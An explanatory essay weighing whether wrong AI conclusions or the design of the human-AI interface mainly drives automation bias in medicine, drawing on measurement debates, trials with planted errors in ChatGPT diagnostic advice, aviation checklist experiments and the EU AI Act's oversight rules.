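# Whether faulty AI conclusions or the human-AI interface is the main cause of automation bias in medicine

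## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. In medicine, the advice comes from software that reads scans, interprets heart tracings, suggests diagnoses or recommends drugs. Clinicians who follow this advice sometimes make mistakes they would not have made alone. Researchers broadly agree that this happens but dispute the main cause. Some blame the AI system's wrong conclusions, some blame how those conclusions reach clinicians, and others blame clinicians' habits and working conditions.

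Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the tissue sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias by having 28 pathology experts make this estimate on 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. In about 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25 percent line when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a prediction on that side. The AI still made the experts more accurate overall. If a pathologist passes a sample with too few tumour cells, the DNA test can come back falsely negative and lead to misguided treatment.

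### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when computers take over more of the work of flying. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a later paper on hiring software, quotes their formal definition, which describes people using a computer's prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". In other words, people treat the computer's answer as a mental shortcut and stop looking for themselves. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, someone acts on the system's wrong advice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues looked for both in professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, in *Automation Bias*.

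An experiment with students shows how each of the two errors can be measured. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes 80 undergraduates who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Some of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map could not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted them. Over the whole session, they still gave more correct responses than students without the aid, about 89 compared with 84.

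Skitka used a comparison group for omission errors but not for commission errors, reasoning that a commission error is logically possible only when there is an aid. The missing comparison matters little in a flight simulator, where few people press a reset button when nothing on the gauges calls for it, but it matters a good deal in medicine, because a doctor working without a computer can misread a heart tracing in exactly the way the computer would have.

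In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues extended the concept to clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) reproduces their definition, which keeps most of the aviation wording and both kinds of error. The full review is part of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012). It narrowed nearly 14,000 search results to 74 usable studies, 30 of them in healthcare, and few of those had set out to study wrong advice. Most reported overall accuracy, which can hide the problem. In one experiment from 1999, two diagnostic programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12 percent of cases and to drop it in 6 percent, but the average shows only a gain of 6 points.

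The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, and from confirmation bias, which is a preference for whatever fits one's existing belief. A clinician who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis because it matches a prior suspicion may be showing confirmation bias more than deference to computers. Counting wrong answers cannot distinguish the two because the final answer is the same in either case.

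### Three ways to count

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to give clinicians cases on which the advice is wrong and count how many of their final decisions match it. However, some of the clinicians who agree with the wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it.

Suppose 100 doctors read an X-ray that shows a fracture, and 30 miss it. An AI system then wrongly reports that there is no fracture. Of the 70 doctors who had found the fracture, 12 change their answer to match the AI's. Of the 30 who had missed it, two look again and find it. Now 40 doctors (30 + 12 − 2) report no fracture, so agreement with the AI is 40 percent. Only ten more doctors are wrong than before the advice, so agreement overstates the effect of the advice fourfold.

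The same example illustrates the other two measures. A negative consultation is a case in which a clinician drops a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, and the example has 12. Excess error is the error rate with wrong advice minus the baseline error rate, which is the rate for the same cases without advice. Here it is 40 percent minus 30 percent, or 10 percentage points.

The gap between agreement and excess error is even wider in real data. Goddard pooled four experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on checking orders for drug infusions. With wrong computer output, participants made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427, or 54 percent. Comparison groups without the computer output made it 172 times out of 407, or 42 percent. Agreement is therefore 54 percent, and excess error is about 12 percentage points. Goddard's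 weighted estimate is a 26 percent higher risk of a wrong decision, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 to 44 percent. The infusion study is harder to compare with the others because its comparison group worked from handwritten orders, but leaving it out barely changes the raw difference. In the oldest of the four experiments, from 1995, 87 percent of decisions made with a wrong computer report were wrong, compared with 70 percent of those made without any report.

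Goddard prefers to measure automation bias by negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing advice, because this measure excludes clinicians who were already wrong. Four earlier studies had found negative consultations in 6 to 11 percent of all cases, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The choice of denominator made a large difference in Goddard's own experiment, in which 26 British general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios, wrote a prescription, saw simulated computer advice and could then revise. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases, and 27 times a doctor replaced a correct prescription with an incorrect one. That is 5.2 percent of all cases but 17.3 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

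Only prescriptions that were correct at first could change from right to wrong. The doctors were right at first in about half of all cases. If that also held for the 156 cases with wrong advice, which is likely because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, the doctors started with about 79 correct prescriptions in those cases and abandoned about a third of them. Figures of 5, 17 and 34 percent can therefore all describe the same 27 decisions. A headline rate means little unless the reader knows how often the system was wrong, and Goddard found that studies rarely stated this.

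Negative consultations can also overstate automation bias, because people sometimes change their minds without any advice. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave their two estimates at least two weeks apart, on a task where experts are known to disagree, and a change from 27 to 24 percent was enough to cross the cutoff. Some of the 7 percent may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much. The doctors in Goddard's study revised their prescriptions immediately, so their judgments had less time to change for unrelated reasons.

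The measure also requires an initial answer, which clinicians don't give if they see the AI output before forming a view. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment that showed the AI's advice either before or after radiologists' initial reading. The investigators secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious a finding looks. They tested whether radiologists followed advice shown first, which they called automation bias. They also tested whether radiologists gave up a correct initial reading after seeing the advice, which they called a revision bias related to anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues count the second behaviour as automation bias too, and the anchoring label is an odd fit. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen, whoever gave it, on the final answer, so a radiologist who reads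 the image first would be anchored to their own reading.

Excess error can be measured in either order, provided the researchers have a baseline from a separate group or from the same clinicians' unaided answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, used the same readers' unaided answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Excess error is a net figure. In the fracture example, it hides two of the twelve doctors whom the advice misled, because two others improved.

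Even with good measures, the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez judged that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### What the dispute is about

In this debate, wrong advice means any AI conclusion that is incorrect for the case, whatever the reason. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a typical example in which software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent it led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for irregular rhythms and blood clots.

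The interface covers how, when and in what form the advice reaches the clinician, and whether the hospital keeps it on record. Goddard's review includes a 2003 experiment in which doctors were more likely to change their decision to match wrong advice when the program displayed it prominently.

User practice covers the clinician's experience, training, order of work, checking habits, and response to time pressure and liability. In the 2025 X-ray study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

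All of these factors can be present in one decision. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department assessing a patient with chest pain. Hospital guidelines direct her to use an AI system, which she believes diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76 percent probability for one condition and names the treatment for it. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. The advice was wrong, the display put one answer well ahead of the rest, and the doctor had little time and an official reason to trust the system. She might have avoided the mistake if any of these had been different.

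A commission error requires wrong advice by definition, so wrong advice would be a cause of every such error if "cause" meant only a necessary condition. But clinicians sometimes reject wrong advice. In Goddard's experiment, every doctor received wrong advice on six scenarios; 15 of the 26 dropped at least one correct prescription and 11 dropped none. (With so few switches, chance alone would leave about eight doctors with none, so the split is weak evidence that some doctors are more susceptible than others.) The question is therefore what leads clinicians to act on wrong advice. The advice itself remains a possible cause, because errors differ in how plausible they look and how often they occur, and an experiment can vary those features separately from the display and the user.

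The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task outside medicine. Participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when corrections took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. The report does not rank these two factors, task design and user attitude.

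## The view that wrong advice is the cause

The simplest explanation of these errors is that the software gave a wrong answer and the clinician believed it. If so, the remedy is more accurate software. Supporters of this view can cite a randomised trial in which the investigators varied only whether the advice was correct.

### A trial that varied only the advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, including how to judge a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The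 investigators provided ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for every case, which the doctors could consult or ignore, and the doctors could also use their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unmodified. The other half received recommendations in which the investigators had planted errors for three of the six cases. According to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

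Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given unmodified advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5 and 76.1 percent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations cause automation bias even in doctors who have AI training and can choose whether to look at the advice.

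The two results overlap more than they seem to, because a doctor who named the wrong disease did badly on both measures. The reasoning score gives credit for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against them, and next steps, but the top diagnosis carries the most weight. The best top diagnosis earned two points in the plan the team filed in April 2025, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). In the later registry entry it earns 18, while a plausible diagnosis or a correct finding earns one.

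### What the gap contains

Both groups had unaltered advice on three of the six cases, and the published averages appear to include those cases. Simple arithmetic supports this. With 22 doctors and six cases each, a group produced 132 answers, and each top diagnosis earned full, half or no credit. A total of 100.5 out of 132 is 76.1 percent, and 119.5 out of 132 is 90.5 percent, which are the published figures. If the averages covered only the three altered cases, there would be 66 answers per group, and no total in whole or half credits would give either figure. (This assumes that every doctor answered every case.)

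The clean cases therefore dilute the effect. The group with planted errors made 19 fewer correct diagnoses than the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the clean cases, the whole shortfall came from the 66 answers where the advice was bad, and the gap on those cases was about 29 points instead of 14. Under the same assumption, the unadjusted difference in reasoning scores doubles from 11.6 points to about 23. The group's scores were also more spread out (a standard deviation of 30.5, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if its doctors did normally on half their cases and worse on the rest. But the assumption could be wrong, because a doctor who caught a planted error might have stopped trusting the sound advice too, and so done worse on the clean cases.

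Making ChatGPT optional diluted the result further. NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted it, and the rest cannot have been misled by advice they never opened. If the errors affected only the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, their gap on the altered cases would be around 41 points. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the headline gap of 14 points understates how much depended on the quality of the advice.

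The gap may overstate the harm done by the bad advice. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the gap between good and bad advice includes the lost benefit of good advice as well as any harm from bad advice. Suppose doctors working alone would get 60 cases in 100 right, and good advice would raise that to 90. If they received bad advice but recognised it as wrong and relied on their own judgement, they would still get 60 right. The gap would be 30 points even though the advice had misled nobody. The registered plan treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias, so these doctors would appear severely biased.

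An earlier trial by the same team gives reason to take this possibility seriously. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with AI training reviewed up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Those with a language model averaged 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6 percent. In the later trial, the doctors with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent overall and perhaps 62 percent on the altered cases, if the doubling above is right. Both figures are well above 42.6. The two trials had different doctors, and the cases and scoring may have differed as well, so the comparison can't establish that bad advice did no harm. But the loss of help could plausibly account for a large part of the gap.

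Studies that also measure clinicians' accuracy without AI can separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported on one such study of 457 clinicians, whose accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent. A standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. The gap between the two is 14.2 points, almost the same as in the Pakistani trial, and about four-fifths of it is harm from the biased model. In the 2025 X-ray study, harm made up only about a quarter of the gap.

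*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI support also lowered accuracy below the baseline. Wrong advice can do harm, but how much it did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is unknown because the trial had no third group working without AI. A small 2021 trial in Japan compared doctors with and without AI support. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that 11 doctors read 16 vignettes with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and 11 read them without it. The list lacked the correct answer for eight of the vignettes.

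### Inaccurate information from any source

In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that its result should be called automation bias. To them, it looks like the known effect of inaccurate information on reasoning, which also occurs when the adviser is human. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis can mislead a doctor, and so can a confident but mistaken colleague.

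Some evidence supports this view. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, cites research in which doctors accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, whichever kind came first. In a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, covered in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), doctors adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

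The name makes no difference to the patient, but it matters when choosing a remedy. If doctors are especially prone to trusting machines, a hospital might teach them to be warier of machines. If false information misleads people whatever its source, that training would not address the cause, and improving accuracy would be a better remedy. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities, because no participants received the same planted errors from a human.

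Showing that human advice has the same effect would prove that the bias is not special to machines, but not that the doctors weighed the advice correctly. They could give too much weight to software and colleagues alike.

### When following the AI is reasonable

A stronger defence of the clinician starts from the fact that even a good adviser is sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor must say whether X-rays show a fracture. She is right in 70 cases out of 100 on her own, the AI is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 34 cases. The AI is right in 27 of these (90 percent of the 30 cases that she gets wrong) and she is right in 7 (70 percent of the 10 cases that it gets wrong). If she cannot tell which 7 cases she has right, she does best to follow the AI every time, which raises her accuracy from 70 to 90 percent.

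She also drops a correct judgement in seven of the ten cases where the AI is wrong. An experimenter who showed her only those ten would record negative consultations in 70 percent of them and might call her badly biased, even though she gave the advice no more weight than it deserved. On this argument, commission errors come with a policy that prevents more errors than it causes, and the way to reduce them is to improve the AI.

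Trials that count all cases, not just those with wrong advice, can show such a net gain. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors with a language model scored almost 29 points higher on average than doctors without one, although the model itself did not get a perfect score.

The argument depends on the doctor being unable to tell good advice from bad. A doctor who can recognise even some of the seven cases should not defer on those. In the Pakistani trial, the investigators chose errors that trained doctors ought to spot, so the vignettes presumably contained evidence against the advice. The doctors also had other sources to check. They could not have known that half the recommendations would be wrong, and they could reasonably expect ChatGPT to be right most of the time, but that does not excuse ignoring contrary findings in a particular case.

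Doctors do not consistently defer too much, either. In the team's earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had already found that access to a model barely raised American doctors' scores, while the model alone scored higher. These doctors had better advice available than they used. Taken together with the harm from wrong advice, this suggests that the problem is less how much doctors trust AI overall than which advice they trust.

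### Four zones

Whether a clinician should defer to the AI depends on the task. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose a framework with four zones of interaction: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. They define the zones by the relative accuracy of the AI and the clinician, and by how often one is right where the other is wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how a clinician and an AI should work together. Suppose each gets 80 cases out of 100 right. If they fail on the same 20 cases and give the same wrong answers, a second opinion from the AI adds nothing. If they fail on different cases, they disagree 40 times and one of them is right each time, so a perfect referee could reach 100 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both would fail on about four cases, and the referee could reach about 96 percent.

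A task is human-dominant when the clinician is much more accurate than the AI and the AI catches little that she misses. Her judgement should then normally stand. When the reverse is true, the task is AI-dominant. Hybrid review and disagreement resolution make sense when each can catch the other's mistakes, because a disagreement is then a useful warning.

AI and doctors make such complementary errors when reading chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, the AI was more accurate on the easier films and the doctors on the difficult ones. Having the AI read first and pass the films it was uncertain about to a doctor gave the best results, better than either the doctors or the AI alone. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and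 Humans* describes a comparable plan for radiology, in which departments would switch between AI-first reading, doctor-first reading and dividing the cases. A trauma centre might have the AI read first overnight and the doctor read first when teaching trainees.

Some doctors and investors think much of medicine is already AI-dominant. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, also posted on the investment firm Khosla Ventures' website, the authors argue that generative AI now rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five basic cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They add that where AI alone is consistently better, a human who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Similarly, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. If the authors are right, a doctor who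 follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong on such a task has usually still made the right choice.

The medical reference service epocrates points out that the essay's evidence comes mostly from vignettes and simulated tasks. Two of the essay's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. Most of the studies used models that newer ones have replaced, so the results probably understate what AI can now do alone. Generalising from written cases to patients is a bigger weakness, because in a vignette somebody has already gathered and organised the facts.

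There are also hints that doctors still add something. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors beat the AI in 31 percent of cases, according to LUMS, the investigators' university. Some of those wins may be due to chance, since imperfect scoring will sometimes put the weaker performer ahead. The later trial, with planted errors, cannot be assigned to any zone because nobody measured its doctors' accuracy without AI.

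### Whether better models would remove the harm

If wrong advice is the main cause, harm should fall as models improve. In the fracture example, raising the AI's accuracy from 90 to 98 percent leaves two wrong answers in 100 cases instead of ten. The doctor would have been right on 1.4 of those two, on average, so the number of correct judgements she gives up by always deferring falls from 7 to 1.4, without any training or a new display.

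The calculation assumes that the remaining errors resemble the ones that have been eliminated, but they may be harder to catch. A better model could make fewer obvious mistakes but still make the plausible ones, which are more likely to get past a doctor who checks. Clinicians may also check less as a system becomes more reliable. Harm could therefore fall more slowly than the error rate, though a model with a fifth of the errors would still do less total harm unless each error became, on average, at least five times as damaging.

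A high score on final diagnoses is a poor guide to how much wrong advice a doctor will get from a model during a consultation. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 language models. The models were getting better at naming the final diagnosis when they had full information, but they remained weak at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could still explain the symptoms, when information was lacking. A model that settles on one disease too early can mislead a doctor about which tests to order, even if it would name the right disease once the results were in. Marc Succi, one of the investigators, warned in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) against assuming that better final answers mean better reasoning. The study appeared in April 2026 and doesn't cover models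 released since, so this weakness may already be smaller.

A perfectly accurate model would prevent commission errors, but some omission errors would remain. For example, a program built to find fractures may correctly report that an X-ray shows none. If the doctor then overlooks a shadow on the lung, which the program was not designed to look for, that is an omission error even though the advice was correct.

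### A necessary condition and a main cause

Critics of this view can object that although a commission error by definition requires wrong advice, that advice need not be its main cause. A fall downstairs likewise requires stairs, but the main cause may be poor lighting, a loose carpet or running.

The best argument for this view is that wrong advice is absent from most consultations with a decent system, and the outcome changes when it appears. Qazi and colleagues showed this in an experiment where two groups had the same training, the same vignettes and the same freedom to ignore ChatGPT. Planting errors in the recommendations for three cases was enough to lower scores. This result does not follow from the definition of automation bias, since the errors might have had no effect.

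This reply correctly explains why doctors did worse in one group than in the other, since only the advice differed systematically between them. But doctors who received the same planted errors did not all fail. If the altered cases were about as hard as the rest, the earlier arithmetic implies that doctors still named the right diagnosis in roughly six out of ten of them. Some had never opened the advice. Others presumably read it and rejected it, and the error itself cannot explain why they did so when their colleagues did not. The trial was not designed to explain this difference, since the investigators kept the form of the advice the same and did not control the doctors' habits.

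"Main cause" can also mean the factor that someone is best placed to change, which depends on who is asking. A company that builds a model can reduce its errors, but a hospital that buys the model can mostly change only how its staff see and use the advice. Such changes can help even when the advice is still wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team again planted errors in three of six cases, and doctors who also saw warning signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

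## The view that the interface is the cause

If warning signals can raise doctors' scores while the planted errors stay the same, some of the harm depends on how the system presents its advice. Supporters of the interface view go further and argue that every system will sometimes be wrong, so the outcome depends on whether its design leads the clinician to check the advice.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke argue in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (npj Digital Medicine, 2022) that regulators and developers have worked on making algorithms fairer and more accurate but have paid less attention to the people who use them. Clinicians often decide in a hurry and with incomplete information, and people in those conditions tend to defer to an authority, copy others or accept the default. A tool that does well in tests of accuracy and ease of use may therefore still fail in a busy clinic. Kostick-Quenet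 and Gerke want developers to run clinical trials in realistic settings and to add interface features that nudge doctors to think before they accept an answer.

Their example is a program that estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure. To confirm or challenge the estimate, doctors could use a short on-screen checklist to record the other clinical, psychological or social factors they considered and any colleagues they consulted. The studies they cite for such features come from outside medicine, mostly from online political discussion and privacy settings. They acknowledge that few of these ideas have reached clinical trials.

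Their argument locates the bias in the user and the remedy in the interface. This does not show that the interface is the cause, because a better interface could correct a bias it did not create, as glasses correct short sight. The stronger claim comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, a NASA report, repeats the psychologist James Reason's view that operators' accidents mostly result from poor design, faulty maintenance and bad management. Segal adds that the layout of a workstation determines where people look and reach, while its procedures determine the order in which they act. On this view, a doctor who accepts a wrong answer without checking is doing what the screen makes easiest.

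### How a display can discourage checking

Much medical software gives a single answer. A mammography program may assign a scan one category on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast finding looks. The radiologist can accept or reject that category, but the program offers no alternatives to compare it with. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's own analysis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which readers chose the right BI-RADS category about 80 percent of the time when the program suggested it. When the program suggested a wrong one, even very experienced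 readers were right only 45.5 percent of the time. The experiment shows how persuasive a single label can be, but it doesn't show whether a list of options would have misled fewer readers.

Fluent text can hide a mistake among correct statements. *Black Box Warning* predicts that clinicians will overlook language models' confabulations, which are plausible inventions. One error it anticipates is starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease. When that infection has reached the lining of the brain, starting the drugs immediately raises the risk of death. A model could write a consultation note with the right drugs, doses and tests but the wrong start date, and the sentence containing the error would read as smoothly as the rest. A colleague unsure of the date would probably hesitate or say so.

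Advice can also steer clinicians before they look at the evidence. Suppose a chest X-ray opens with the word "pneumonia" beside it. The radiologist looks for a shadow that would fit, finds a faint one and misses a broken rib. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke warn that AI advice can prime users to pay more attention to whatever confirms it. They suggest that hospitals consider timing, for example whether a team sees a prediction before or after deciding that a patient is a candidate for treatment.

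Sometimes accepting the advice is less work than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient, and risks being held liable if the tool turns out to be right. A hospital could reduce the paperwork by redesigning a form, but the liability would remain. According to the sonographers' review, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. The labelling experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* supports the general point, because people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

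Checking an AI's work can be slow even when the software allows it. In radiotherapy, programs outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the treatment team can aim the radiation. The outline runs through a stack of images, and an error may appear on only a few of them. A clinician can approve the whole set in seconds but may need many minutes to inspect it. A display that went straight to the doubtful images would make checking faster without changing the outline. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of these tools, lists showing uncertainty and explaining the AI's reasoning among the possible ways to prevent automation bias.

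A display that doesn't show uncertainty makes it difficult for users to calibrate their trust, which means relying on advice more when it is more likely to be right. For example, a pharmacist might use software that photographs the tablets in a bottle and compares them with the prescription. If it shows the same green tick for a sharp photograph and a blurred one, the pharmacist cannot tell which bottles need a second look. The missing information can also lead to too little trust. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a 2025 trial, cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake trusted it less, even though it still predicted better than people did. A pharmacist who knew that the software was less reliable with blurred photographs could distrust those results and keep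 relying on the rest.

All six mechanisms are plausible, but most of these examples show only that a mechanism could cause errors. To show that it does, an experiment must change the display while keeping the wrong advice the same.

### The engine-fire experiment

An early flight-simulator experiment on pilots, described in *Electronic Checklists* by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), came close to doing this. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when the study's automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, 75 percent complied, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist. The details, most of which Segal reports, make the result less clear than it first appears.

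Twenty-four pilots from one US airline flew as 12 two-person crews. The investigators randomly assigned four crews to each of three checklists. Shortly after take-off from San Francisco, in an area where birds had been sighted, a fire warning for the left engine came on for nine seconds. Both engines lost power, but the instruments showed the left one recovering and the right one getting worse. Shutting down the left engine was a mistake because it left the crew with the more damaged one.

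Mosier later said that the electronic aids automatically displayed the checklist for a fire in the left engine, which included shutting that engine down, and displayed nothing about the right engine. The crews with paper checklists had their emergency procedures in a booklet. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, explain that pilots had to acknowledge every item on the manual electronic checklist, while the automatic one could mark about 70 percent of the items itself once they were completed.

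| Checklist | Where the crew found the fire procedure | Who marked the steps complete | Crews that shut down the left engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | In a printed booklet | The pilots kept track themselves | 1 of 4 |
| Manual electronic | On a screen, automatically | A pilot touched each item and the computer verified it | 2 of 4 |
| Automatic electronic | On a screen, automatically | The computer marked the items it could sense | 3 of 4 (one crew restarted it at once) |

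The famous percentages therefore represent three crews that shut the engine down in the automatic group and one in the other group. Suppose the checklist had no effect and four of the eight crews would have shut the engine down whichever version they had. Random assignment would still have put at least three of those four in the automatic group about 24 percent of the time. The result is consistent with the interface view but only weakly supports it.

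Other measures from the same flights gave different results. All 12 crews landed safely. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit gave the automatic crews the highest overall ratings, and two other experts who watched the videos found no systematic difference between the groups. Segal thought the rating scales were too crude to settle the matter.

### Format or authority

Even a larger version of this experiment would not show why the electronic checklist misled crews. Every crew saw the same false fire warning, but only crews with the electronic checklist then saw a computer select the procedure for it. They may have followed the steps because the next one was already in front of them, an effect of format, or because they assumed that the computer had diagnosed the problem, an effect of perceived authority. The comparison between paper and screen changed both at once. A computer selected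 the procedure in both electronic versions, so comparing those two tests format more cleanly, but their results differ by only one crew.

Mosier and colleagues favoured an explanation based on format. As the checklist became more automated, crews discussed fewer pieces of information about the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues also compared pilots who used a checklist with pilots who worked from memory, and concluded that memorised steps and automated checklists both discourage people from gathering information. Memorised steps involve no computer to defer to, so this is evidence against explaining the effect by the computer's authority.

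Skitka's questionnaire for the students with the monitoring aid supports the same conclusion. They estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Since they underrated its reliability on average, an inflated opinion of it cannot explain why they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

Perceived authority may still matter when contrary evidence is easy to see. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, earlier work by Skitka's group found that, in this situation, belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. Effort and attention mattered more when people had to work to find the evidence. The same display could therefore produce errors for different reasons, depending on how easy the evidence is to find.

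Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to define two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, people follow the advice without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong kind, they follow the advice even though they know about the contrary evidence. A cardiologist who never opens the heart tracing behind a computer's diagnosis shows the weak kind, and putting the tracing beside the diagnosis could help. If she studies the tracing, sees a normal rhythm and still accepts the computer's report of atrial fibrillation, she shows the strong kind, and easier access to the tracing would not help. For both kinds, Jovchevski and colleagues propose designs that add friction, such as software that prompts users to reflect or shows them reasons to doubt the advice.

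### What regulators assume

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, according to Toro-Tobon. Such review is a safeguard only if clinicians notice the AI's errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, names automation bias and applies to high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The article does not prescribe a particular display or limit how often users may follow wrong advice.

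Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The sonographers' review describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. A company could meet the awareness requirement by putting a warning in the training material, without changing the screen where the error occurs, although the broader duty to make oversight effective might require more.

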